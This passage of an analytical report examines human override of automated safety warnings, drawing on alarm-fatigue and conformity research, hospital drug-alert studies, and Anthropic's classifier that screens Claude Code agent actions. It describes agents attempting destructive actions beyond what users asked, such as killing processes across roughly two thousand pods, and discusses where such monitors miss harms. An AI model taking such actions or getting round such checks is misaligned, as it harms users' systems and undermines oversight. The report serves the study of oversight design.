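# When a trusted person overrules an automated safety warning: evidence and design for human oversight of AI

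## An AI warning that a person can set aside

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they measure its success by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Because people can't watch everything, many organisations add an automated system that issues a warning, or flag, when an action or situation may be dangerous. A person can often decide to proceed despite the warning, and that decision is called an override.

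Organisations have good reasons to let people override warnings. Automated systems raise false alarms (warnings when there is no danger), and people often know things that no system has recorded. But a busy or deferential person can also dismiss a correct warning, and the accident that the safeguard was meant to prevent may then happen.

### From detection to decision

Suppose an engineer at an online shop has prepared a clean-up job that will delete an old customer database. An AI system that checks every such command before it reaches the servers finds that a billing program read from the database forty minutes ago and that the newest backup is five weeks old. It holds the command and shows the engineer both facts. The engineer reads them and mentions the problem in the team's chat. The head of engineering replies, "That's fine, go ahead." The engineer must now decide whether to run the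 command.

The engineer here is the recipient, the person who sees the warning and would have to act on it. The head of engineering is the authorised person, who is entitled to set it aside. One person can be both, since, as Gaube and colleagues stress, these are roles and not individuals. When two people fill the roles, the warning's effect depends on how the recipient describes it as well as how it is read. The head of engineering may never have opened the warning and may be responding to the engineer's one-line paraphrase.

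This chain can fail at any point. If the AI fails to detect a problem (a miss), diligence later in the chain can't make up for it. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* gives a checklist, drawn from research on warnings, for the steps between the warning appearing on screen and the person acting. The person has to notice the warning, pay attention to it long enough to take it in, understand it, and know what to do about it. Even then, they may not believe it, may see little reason to comply, or may lack the means to. Designers can help people notice a warning by choosing how forcefully it interrupts them. A screen that blocks the task until the user acts, as the database warning does, is harder to ignore than a small icon that changes colour.

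*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a check of this sort already in use in the company's programming agent. A classifier examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. Within the company, the check caught an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software), with deletions queued that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. For a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, the classifier should never give approval, whatever the user says. The user can still switch the mode off or run the command by hand.

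### Four outcomes

A warning is either true or false, and people either heed it or override it. For the database that gives four cases:

| | Staff heed the warning | Staff override the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **True warning:** billing still needs the data | The deletion stops and the data survive | The deletion goes ahead and the shop loses its billing records |
| **False alarm:** the "billing program" was a forgotten test script | A harmless job waits while people investigate | The harmless job goes ahead |

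Two of these are mistakes. The one at top right causes the harm in this example, but the one at bottom left can also hurt people, as when a doctor withholds a needed drug because of a mistaken alert. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes the bottom-left mistake more likely.

The bottom right cell shows why an override is not in itself a failure. Hospitals have the best records on this, because clinicians who order drugs by computer see constant alerts about allergies, doses and interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, used charts and guidelines to judge whether each override was appropriate, and the share they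 judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Clinicians' most common reasons for overriding an alert were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

Of two studies in that review, the one with the higher override rate also had the larger share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate. In one intensive care setting, clinicians overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. In a study of dose alerts for patients with weak kidneys, clinicians overrode 78.2%, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of those overrides appropriate. Each research team wrote its own criteria for "appropriate", which probably explains some of the difference. Five of the studies in the review tracked harm from drugs, and all five recorded more of it when overrides were inappropriate.

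An override is justified if it was right given the information available at the time, whatever happened afterwards. Suppose the head of engineering had confirmed that morning that billing had moved to a new database, and had seen a fresh copy of the old one. If the company later loses some records because of a hidden fault in that copy, the override was still justified. Now suppose the head typed "that's fine" from a train without opening the warning, and no harm followed because the database turned out to be junk. That override was still a poor one. A company that reviews only the overrides that ended in accidents will miss it, and the head will keep overriding warnings without reading them.

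### Two routes to a wrong override

Some wrong overrides happen because people have stopped reading the warning. Cranor describes habituation, in which a stimulus loses its effect as people get used to it, so users come to ignore indicators they see often. A lasting fall in appropriate responses caused by many warnings is usually called alert fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" for much the same thing in programmers, who approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. In the invented company, an engineer who has clicked through thirty deletion warnings since Monday might click through this one too, without anyone senior telling them to.

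People also wrongly override warnings they have read and understood. The engineer knows that billing may be using the database and is worried enough to raise it, but goes ahead because they give a trusted person's reply more weight than the warning.

In practice, distrust of a warning mixes with trust in the person who overrules it. Cranor notes that past false alarms also make users less inclined to take an indicator seriously, and an engineer who half expects the flag to be wrong will need very little reassurance from a superior to dismiss it. The two are still worth distinguishing, because a log of button presses records them identically.

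### Why a senior person's word wins

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gives the classic account of why people go along with others. Informational influence is accepting what another person conveys as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to what another person expects, often to avoid disapproval or sanction. Deutsch and Gerard add that the two commonly occur together.

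When the head says "That's fine, go ahead," an engineer may press the button because they are persuaded or because they are afraid to object. One engineer decides that the head, who designed this migration, must know that the billing reads are leftovers. Another is still fairly sure the head is wrong but presses the button anyway, remembering how the last person to hold up a release was treated.

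The first engineer may well be right to defer. If the head knows about this database, deferring is a sensible use of evidence, and it goes wrong only when the engineer overestimates what the head knows. The second engineer's compliance adds no evidence about the database.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate informational from normative influence. They asked 101 students to match the length of a line with one of three others, an easy task, after three supposed fellow participants gave the same wrong answer on two-thirds of the trials. Students given no other instructions made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group when face to face, and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions and answered by button. People doing such a task alone make less than one. Most of the effect therefore remained when students couldn't see one another, which looks like informational influence. But many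 students hadn't grasped that their answers were anonymous, so the true normative share is probably larger than the gap between the two figures. A further group, also behind partitions, heard that the teams with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. They made 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as the other group behind partitions, even though going along with the others hurt their team's chances. About half of them mentioned feeling an obligation to the group. An engineering team with a shared deadline is in a similar position.

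Rank adds to this. An authority gradient is a difference in standing that makes it hard for a junior person to contradict a senior one. In *Low on the Totem Pole*, the physician Wachter (2005) describes a medical student who watched a colleague insert a urinary catheter in an operating room without the usual sterile preparation. The student was new, thought the practice might differ for children, and kept quiet. Three days after the operation, the patient had a fever and an infected urine culture. Both influences were present, since the student doubted his own knowledge and was about as junior as anyone in the room. Wachter distinguishes being *an* authority (knowing the subject) from being *in* authority (holding the rank), which matches the two influences fairly well. A head of engineering is usually both, but in an intensive care unit an experienced nurse often knows more about the setting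 than the higher-ranking doctors do.

PSNet's *Hierarchy and medical error*, a summary of a systematic review, also lists fear of retribution, of exposure and of undermining senior clinicians among the reasons that trainees in particular stay silent.

A warning on a screen is at some disadvantage against a trusted person. Deutsch and Gerard argued that a measuring instrument that contradicts a person's own eyes could hardly exert normative influence, the pressure to meet others' expectations, except in the most indirect sense. If that holds for AI, a warning can influence people only through the information it gives, while the head of engineering can influence them through both information and rank. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the warning may still have influence. In its experiment with 165 people, a supposed AI that gave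 a sentence or two of reasons swayed moral judgements about as much as a unanimous human group did, and an AI that gave only answers swayed them less. The researchers suspect that the mechanism differs from ordinary social pressure. However, none of the participants had to choose between the AI and a boss.

Normative pressure can also push people away from a machine's advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people classify blurred images. They gave their own answer and could then switch to an AI's. All of them expected a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy and luck. Half also expected the caller to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer. That half switched 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. The effect is small, but the caller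 was a stranger whose opinion had no practical consequences for them. The pressure may be stronger for an engineer who stops a release because "the AI flagged it" and has to keep working with colleagues who know about the decision.

### Different routes, different remedies

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) includes a useful test from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Under this test, an overseer is effective only with the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over their own conduct (which tiredness reduces), and the motivation to oversee properly. The engineer who clicks from habit pays too little attention to get the knowledge. The engineer who trusts the head too much has the wrong knowledge. The engineer who is afraid knows enough and could stop the job, but has a strong motive not to.

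Training staff to challenge their seniors doesn't help if nobody read the warning. The remedy then is fewer or better warnings, or none. Cranor treats warnings as a last resort, for hazards that designers can't remove. If staff defer because of misplaced trust, they need facts, starting with what the head knows about the database that the AI didn't. If they defer out of fear, what happens to people who object has to change. Wachter reports a survey in which virtually every airline pilot wanted colleagues to question a suspected mistake, while nearly half of surgeons did not want their coworkers to raise safety concerns during surgery. A more prominent flag won't help a nurse working for one of those surgeons. Managers who respond to deference by adding more and louder warnings may even do harm, if everyone stops reading them.

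Writing down one's own judgement before hearing the others seems to reduce both kinds of influence. When Deutsch and Gerard's students did this, errors fell to 1.67 face to face and 1.37 behind partitions. When they wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial, errors fell only to 3.90, so part of the benefit seems to have come from believing that others could see what they had written.

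Designers still have to work out when a right to override makes the arrangement safer and when less safe. Some overrides make things worse. Almog cites Angelova and colleagues' study of a bail court, in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations.

The trade can be put in a line of algebra. Compare a warning that people may override with the strictest kind of hard stop, a block that nobody can lift. Let *p* be the share of warnings that are true, *a* the share of true warnings that people override, and *b* the share of false alarms that they override. Let *H* be the cost of the harm and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless action. The right to override pays when

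(1 − *p*) × *b* × *C* > *p* × *a* × *H*.

If 20 of every 100 deletion warnings are true, a head of engineering who overrides 90% of all warnings releases 72 harmless jobs and 18 destructive ones. Giving that person the right to override does more good than harm only if running a destructive job is less than four times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A head who checks before overriding, and overrides 90% of the false alarms but only 5% of the true warnings, releases 72 harmless jobs and one destructive one. That head should have the right as long as a destructive job is less than 72 times as bad. With a tested backup, it is perhaps ten times as bad, so only the careful head should be able to override. With a five-week-old backup and live billing records, it could easily be more than 72 times as bad, in which case neither head should.

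## Setting how often the AI warns

In the example at the end of the last section, 20 of every 100 warnings were true. Most people who oversee an AI will see a smaller share, because dangerous actions are usually rare and even a good detector then produces mostly false alarms. Staff who have seen enough false alarms may not read the next warning at all.

### Why most warnings about rare dangers are false

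Suppose the online shop's AI checks 10,000 commands in a month, and 10 of them would do serious damage. The shop can choose between two detectors. A sensitive one catches 90% of dangerous commands and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A strict one catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

The sensitive detector flags 9 of the 10 dangerous commands and 5% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 500. Staff therefore see about 509 warnings, of which 9 are true, so the positive predictive value (the share of warnings that are true) is under 2%. The strict detector flags 8 dangerous commands and about 10 harmless ones, so its positive predictive value is about 44%.

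A salesperson could honestly describe the sensitive detector as 95% accurate, since it classifies about 9,500 of the 10,000 commands correctly. The arithmetic is easier to see in odds:

odds that a warning is true = odds that any command is dangerous × (share of dangerous commands flagged ÷ share of harmless commands flagged).

Before any warning, the odds that a command is dangerous are 1 to 999. A warning from the sensitive detector multiplies those odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, which gives about 1 to 55. A warning from the strict detector multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.001, or 800, which gives about 4 to 5. Almost all of the difference comes from the false positive rate. Cutting it from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the odds by 50, while raising the share of dangerous commands caught from 80% to 90% increases them by an eighth.

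Even a strict detector can give mostly false warnings when danger is rare. If just one command in 10,000 were dangerous, about 7% of the strict detector's warnings would be true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) report in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that a low positive predictive value (the share of warnings that are true) is common even when a detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict.

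### How people treat alarms that are mostly false

After enough false alarms, people usually respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) reports experiments on this effect that begin with a simple threat, then vary the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and the time people have to protect themselves. One chapter covers attempts to regain credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms.

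Later experiments measured the loss. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all or none.

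Matching, or answering alarms at the same rate that they are true, works badly when people can't tell true alarms from false ones, even though it feels like a fair compromise. If 75% of alarms are true, a student who answers a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for a student who answers every alarm. If 25% are true, a student who matches ignores three of every four true alarms.

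Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people and covered a wider range. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while containers of finished product went by, about six a minute. A red light meant the alarm system had rated a container as faulty. The student then had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass, and could not check it first. Students gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, and the points counted towards their pay.

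The alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones in every group. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. Students practised on 100 containers and then learned the exact figures.

By the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time answered almost all. So a detector that works well in one team may fail with the same settings in a team that makes fewer dangerous requests, because a smaller share of its warnings will be true and people may start ignoring them.

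Students varied widely around these averages. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Ignoring every alarm is the best policy when fewer than half are true, equal points are at stake, and there is no way to check. Students with unreliable alarms also got more arithmetic done, so the 16 who ignored theirs weren't being lazy. A lost customer database is far worse than a needless pause, so the shop's engineers should keep responding even when well under half of the warnings are true, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would.

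In some driving studies, however, the reliability of warnings made little difference to how people responded. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes ignored both reliable and unreliable sound cues. The paper also cites driving-simulator studies in which compliance hardly changed with the rate of false alarms. Reliability may matter less to drivers because they can see the road for themselves.

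In Manzey and colleagues' second chemical plant experiment, students could check an alarm against the underlying data, though doing so took time away from another task. They ignored far fewer alarms when they could check. They still ignored few when checking took more effort, though the extra workload of a further task did affect the result. This is a good reason for the database warning to show the engineer the two facts behind the flag (the recent billing read and the age of the backup) rather than rely on the word "dangerous".

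Meyer, whose work Manzey and colleagues build on, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a warning comes, from reliance, which is holding back when none comes. On Meyer's account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Later studies disagree about how separate these effects are, and several found that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance. In the chemical plant experiment, students almost always left containers with a green light alone. Only the group whose green lights were right just 41% of the time intervened on a significant number of them.

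An AI that watches for rare dangers will rarely miss enough of them for staff to notice. With the strict detector, 9,982 commands would go through without a warning in a month, and 2 of those would be dangerous. Staff wouldn't notice that failure rate, so they wouldn't look for the 2 dangerous commands. A team that chooses the strict detector needs protection that doesn't depend on a warning, such as a recent backup.

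### Choosing the threshold

Most detectors give each action a score, and the designer decides how high the score must be before anyone sees a warning. We can treat the shop's two detectors as one system at two settings. Which setting stops more harm depends on how people respond to the warnings. Because the company is invented, the response rates in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed response | Sensitive setting (509 warnings) | Strict setting (18 warnings) |
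|---|---|---|
| Staff heed every warning | 9 dangerous commands stopped, 500 harmless ones held up | 8 stopped, 10 held up |
| Staff heed 15% of warnings at the sensitive setting and 60% at the strict one | 1.4 stopped, 75 held up | 4.8 stopped, 6 held up |
| Staff match their response to the share of warnings that are true | 0.2 stopped, 9 held up | 3.6 stopped, 4 held up |

The 15% is generous, because the students in the chemical plant managed about that with alarms that were five times as likely to be true. The 60% is a guess, a little below the 66% that Manzey and colleagues recorded among students who answered some of their alarms when half were true. All three rows assume that staff can't tell true warnings from false ones, which is too pessimistic if they can see the facts.

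The strict setting detects fewer dangers but stops more of them in both lower rows. The sensitive setting does better only if staff heed its true warnings at least eight-ninths as often as they would heed those from the strict one. Staff with few other duties might manage that, but at two minutes each, the sensitive setting's 509 warnings take 17 hours a month, while the strict setting's 18 take 36 minutes.

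If staff heed every warning, a severe enough harm justifies any number of false alarms. Moving from the strict to the sensitive setting adds one true warning and about 490 false ones, so the change is worthwhile if the harm is more than about 490 times as bad as blocking a harmless command. In the middle row, however, the change is never worthwhile, because staff at the sensitive setting stop fewer dangerous commands and hold up more harmless ones. A worse harm only strengthens the case for the strict setting. If the shop can't accept the two dangers that the strict setting misses, it should add a safeguard such as a second automated check or a hard stop, rather than send more warnings to the same tired people.

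The example also shows why a designer should judge a threshold change by the warnings it adds, not by the average over all warnings. At the sensitive setting, 9 of the 509 warnings are true, which is poor but perhaps tolerable. Of the warnings added by moving to that setting, only about 1 in 490 is true. A designer can get these counts by running several thresholds silently over past commands. Response rates are harder to measure because the shop would have to plant a few dangers.

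Anthropic has published real figures for a choice like this. Its check on the Claude Code programming agent begins with a fast filter that leans towards blocking. On 10,000 actions by agents its own staff were using, the filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 6.6%. A slower second pass reconsiders only what the filter flagged. With both passes, the check wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless actions, but it missed 17% of those that went too far.

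If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, as in the shop, the filter alone would give about 860 warnings, 1% of them correct. The two passes together would give about 48, 17% of them correct. That is a large improvement for roughly one more missed danger a month. However, the miss rates are based on only 52 actions, so a handful of cases could change them a lot. Anthropic also made false alarms less disruptive. When an action is blocked, the agent first tries another route, and the person is notified only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

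### What a 90% override rate can mean

Hospital drug alerts are the best-documented case of a low threshold. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a smaller meta-analysis of 16 articles, found a rate of 90%. Its measure of disagreement between studies was 100%, meaning that practically all the variation reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average doesn't describe any particular hospital.

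Careful doctors can override 90% of alerts if most of the alerts are wrong. The publisher Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months were clinically appropriate. A doctor who heeded those 28 and dismissed the rest would have had an override rate of 93%, and the actual rate was over 90%. Someone who judges every warning correctly has an override rate equal to the share of warnings that are false, which is 98% for the shop's sensitive detector.

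This doesn't show that the doctors overrode the right warnings, because they could have reached the same figure by heeding the wrong 28. Checking that requires reviewing individual overrides, and the studies vary even more in what they found when they did so. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and that only five of the 44 studies they reviewed assessed what happened to patients.

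In a study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues, tabulated by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about weak kidneys. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. The two kinds of alert had different problems, which a manager couldn't tell from the override rates alone. The allergy alerts were mostly wrong or irrelevant, and the hospital could drop many of them. The kidney alerts were mostly right, but clinicians weren't acting on them.

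*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) shows that some false alarms come from errors in patients' allergy records. Staff in six intensive care units gave "inaccurate warning" as their reason for 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers examined the 93 that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions and judged 61 of these overrides appropriate, including 40 of the 48 for allergies. One record listed a reaction to seafood as an allergy to iodine, which set off an alert when someone ordered the heart drug amiodarone. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries during the patient's stay, so the others could set off the same alert with the next order.

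The reviewers found none of the 15 overrides of drug interaction warnings appropriate. Their strict standard counted any interaction that put the patient at risk, however rare the harm. Still, complaints that a warning is inaccurate seem to be a good way to find faulty allergy warnings but a poor way to find faulty interaction warnings, and someone should check each complaint before switching off a warning.

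Button clicks are an unreliable record of how doctors respond to alerts. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) identifies three studies that measured acceptance both by the button the doctor pressed and by the patient's chart afterwards. Acceptance was 18% by button and 47% by chart in one study, 26% and 41% in another, and 40% and 66% in the third. Doctors had dismissed the alert and then lowered the dose or changed the drug, though some would have done so without the alert. The reasons doctors give for dismissing an alert can instead overstate what they do. When prescribers in another study gave "will monitor" as their reason, researchers found evidence of monitoring only 36% of the time.

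At one pharmacy service, 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts in three months, an average of nearly 1,300 each. According to *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review (DUR) alerts*, they gave the same stock reason, "Clinician Reviewed", for 89.4% of the overrides, so nobody can tell from the log whether they reviewed those alerts.

### Telling fatigue from bad warnings

A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, though researchers and managers often treat it as proof. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of electronic alerts for clinicians and found only one that set out how to tell whether fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

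The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Ray and colleagues argue that tired people would override every type of alert at about the same rate. In Nanji's study the rates ran from 24.4% for one type to 85.0% for another, so the clinicians were evidently telling the types apart. Interaction alerts had the worst overrides but not the highest override rate. The clinicians may have misjudged how serious these interactions were, in which case clearer information about severity would help more than reducing the number of alerts, which could remove some true ones.

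Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a busy season. They say nobody has tested the proposal. It would be demanding to use, because an organisation would need a baseline from the first weeks and someone to judge which responses were right. The measure would also show no fatigue if staff ignored a useless warning from the first day, because their responses would never fall.

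False alarms aren't the only cause of such a fall. Repetition alone can cause habituation, so a long run of true warnings could also dull people's responses. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians pass over true alerts along with false ones. Junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described several stages of this, including sometimes not seeing an alert at all and sometimes seeing it but taking in very little. They thought that, as a result, patients had missed doses and received drugs they were allergic to.

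### A trial with an AI programming agent

Before its automated check became the default, Claude Code normally asked the user to approve commands one at a time. This amounts to a warning system with a threshold near zero, in which the user sees nearly every command even though nearly all of them are harmless.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a trial of how well people perform under these conditions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran.

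Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers caught 143 (13.6%) and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed level.

The check blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers caught, and another 800 that they had approved. Having a person review every prompt as well would have caught only 6 more, raising the total from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 5% of what the check missed, which is worse than their overall rate, so in this trial they added little as a second line of defence.

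Anthropic has an interest in the result. It published the trial in the announcement that made the automated check the default, and it sells the agent, which can run longer without stopping when the check is on. The setting was also artificial, because the testers had no stake in the code. An engineer about to touch a live customer database would probably read more carefully. The post also doesn't include the number of harmless commands the check blocked during the trial, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-positive rate on the company's internal traffic is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from an earlier evaluation.

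The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by these factors, since the testers had as little at stake at the start of a session as at the end. It could be due to habituation, distrust after dozens of harmless prompts, or tiredness. The trial can't separate these causes, because harmless prompts accumulated as the session went on.

Figures from ordinary use show the same pattern. Users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they do push back when the question is worth their attention. Part of the gap must come from the questions themselves, since most single commands deserve approval, while a user may reject a safe plan because they'd prefer another approach. Even so, plans arrive less often and give the user something to think about, so a designer who wants real human judgement would do better to ask for it at the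 planning stage.

Too many prompts also lead people to remove the safeguard. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands through without asking, and most of them had a rule that allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off. An organisation that counts only the prompts its staff answer would miss both the rules and the disabled prompts.

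The company also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

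### Fewer warnings, sent to the right person

The obvious remedy is to issue fewer warnings, though the evidence for it is mixed. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* found that override rates stayed high even after hospitals had significantly reduced the number of alerts. The reductions may still have helped, because the override rate can stay high even when many false alarms are removed. Suppose 10 of 100 warnings are true, so a perfect reader overrides 90% of them. If half of the false alarms are removed, that reader still overrides 45 of the remaining 55, or 82%, even though the number of warnings to read has fallen by nearly half. A hospital should judge the reduction by whether people now act on more of the true warnings.

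Which alerts to cut depends on how often overriding them is appropriate. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with alerts about allergies, duplicate drugs and the hospital's list of preferred drugs, because reviewers found large proportions of those overrides appropriate. Other alerts are sound in principle but appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted physicians to verify a new patient's home medications if they opened the task before the pharmacists had done their part. Changing when it appears would remove the false alarms without losing any useful warnings.

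For an AI agent, a designer can also skip the check for actions that are easy to undo. Anthropic's check lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without review, since programmers can reverse those edits. Only actions that could do lasting damage reach the classifier. In the shop, deleting a table that the system can restore in a minute doesn't need a warning.

Another common remedy is to sort warnings into tiers, so that the most serious interrupt the user forcefully and the rest appear as quiet notes. Studies conflict on how much this helps. Paterno and colleagues compared hospital systems and found that clinicians complied more often when interaction alerts were tiered by severity. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a laboratory study, Bliss (1993) found that an alarm's urgency had a modest effect on response rates. But when Hussain and colleagues compared designs across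 studies, tiered alerts didn't perform notably better than other pop-ups.

Some of the conflict may come from how researchers count acceptance. The top tier should contain more true warnings, so people will accept more of them even if the label has no effect. Hussain and colleagues excluded studies that changed a whole alert system but reported acceptance only for the most urgent alerts, because they suspected some researchers of picking the flattering number. Tiers probably help when lower-tier warnings stop interrupting people. Adding a red border to a warning that still appears 500 times a month is unlikely to do much.

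The best result in that review came from changing who receives the warning. Hussain and colleagues compared 15 studies of pop-ups that interrupted prescribers with 7 studies of other arrangements. Patients' charts showed whether the prescription changed. Prescribers accepted 38.7% of the advice from pop-ups and 61.6% from the alternatives. In four of the seven alternatives, the alert went to a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber.

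The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only seven studies, and they covered different drugs in different hospitals. But Hussain and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. They suggest that pharmacists filter out irrelevant alerts before contacting the doctor, that checking drugs is already their job, and that they are more polite than computer alerts. The filtering matters most for the base-rate problem. If a pharmacist reads 100 alerts and passes on only the 10 that seem real, most of the warnings the doctor receives will be true, and the hospital won't have to raise the detector's threshold, which would make it miss more dangers.

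The pharmacist still has to read all 100, so this works only where the reader has time and can quickly tell true warnings from false ones. In the shop, the database warning went to the engineer who wanted to delete the data, who didn't know why a billing program had read from it forty minutes earlier. Someone on the billing team could probably have found out with one look at the program's schedule.

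## Estimating how far people follow a senior person against a warning

Suppose the shop sends its database warning to someone on the billing team, who reads it, knows that a live program needs the data, and says so. The head of engineering still answers, "That's fine, go ahead." Reducing false alarms won't help here, because the recipient already believes the warning. A designer needs to know how often people in this position go along with the senior person. Psychologists and medical educators have studied similar situations, and the share of people who went along ranged from about one in ten to nearly everyone.

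### An overdose with the limit on the label

The best-known hospital test is by Hofling and colleagues, described in Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. A researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. None of them had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of Astroten, although the label gave a daily maximum of 10 mg. Hospital rules also forbade telephone orders, and the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the pills, which were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped them before any reached a patient.

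In interviews soon afterwards, about half of those 21 nurses said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The 95% figure therefore includes both nurses who missed the warning and nurses who deferred to the doctor. Only ten or eleven knowingly exceeded the limit, but that is still nearly everyone who noticed it, since only one nurse refused.

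Hofling's experiment had no comparison in which, for example, another nurse made the same request by telephone, so it can't show how much of the compliance came from the doctor's rank. The nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused. Nurses had probably stopped taking the rule against telephone orders seriously because it was broken so often, much as people stop heeding a warning after constant false alarms.

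Rank and Jacobson repeated the test in 1977, but the caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. Both samples are small, but chance doesn't explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 77% to almost 100% in Hofling's study and about 1% to 35% in Rank and Jacobson's.

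JoVE, a publisher of science videos, attributes the drop to the chance to discuss the order with others. That may be right, but all three changes happened at once. The nurses should, if anything, have been more likely to obey a physician they knew than a stranger on the telephone, so the drop probably came from the familiar drug, the presence of colleagues, or both.

An engineer who doesn't know the database, can't check the warning and has nobody to ask is in much the same position as Hofling's nurses. An engineer who can see the billing read and can message a teammate is closer to Rank and Jacobson's nurses.

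### When "go ahead" is evidence

The nurses who trusted the doctor's dose were being reasonable, since doctors usually know more about doses. Their mistake was to treat the doctor's confidence as proof that someone had checked the dose. The odds calculation for the shop's detectors shows how much that mistake matters.

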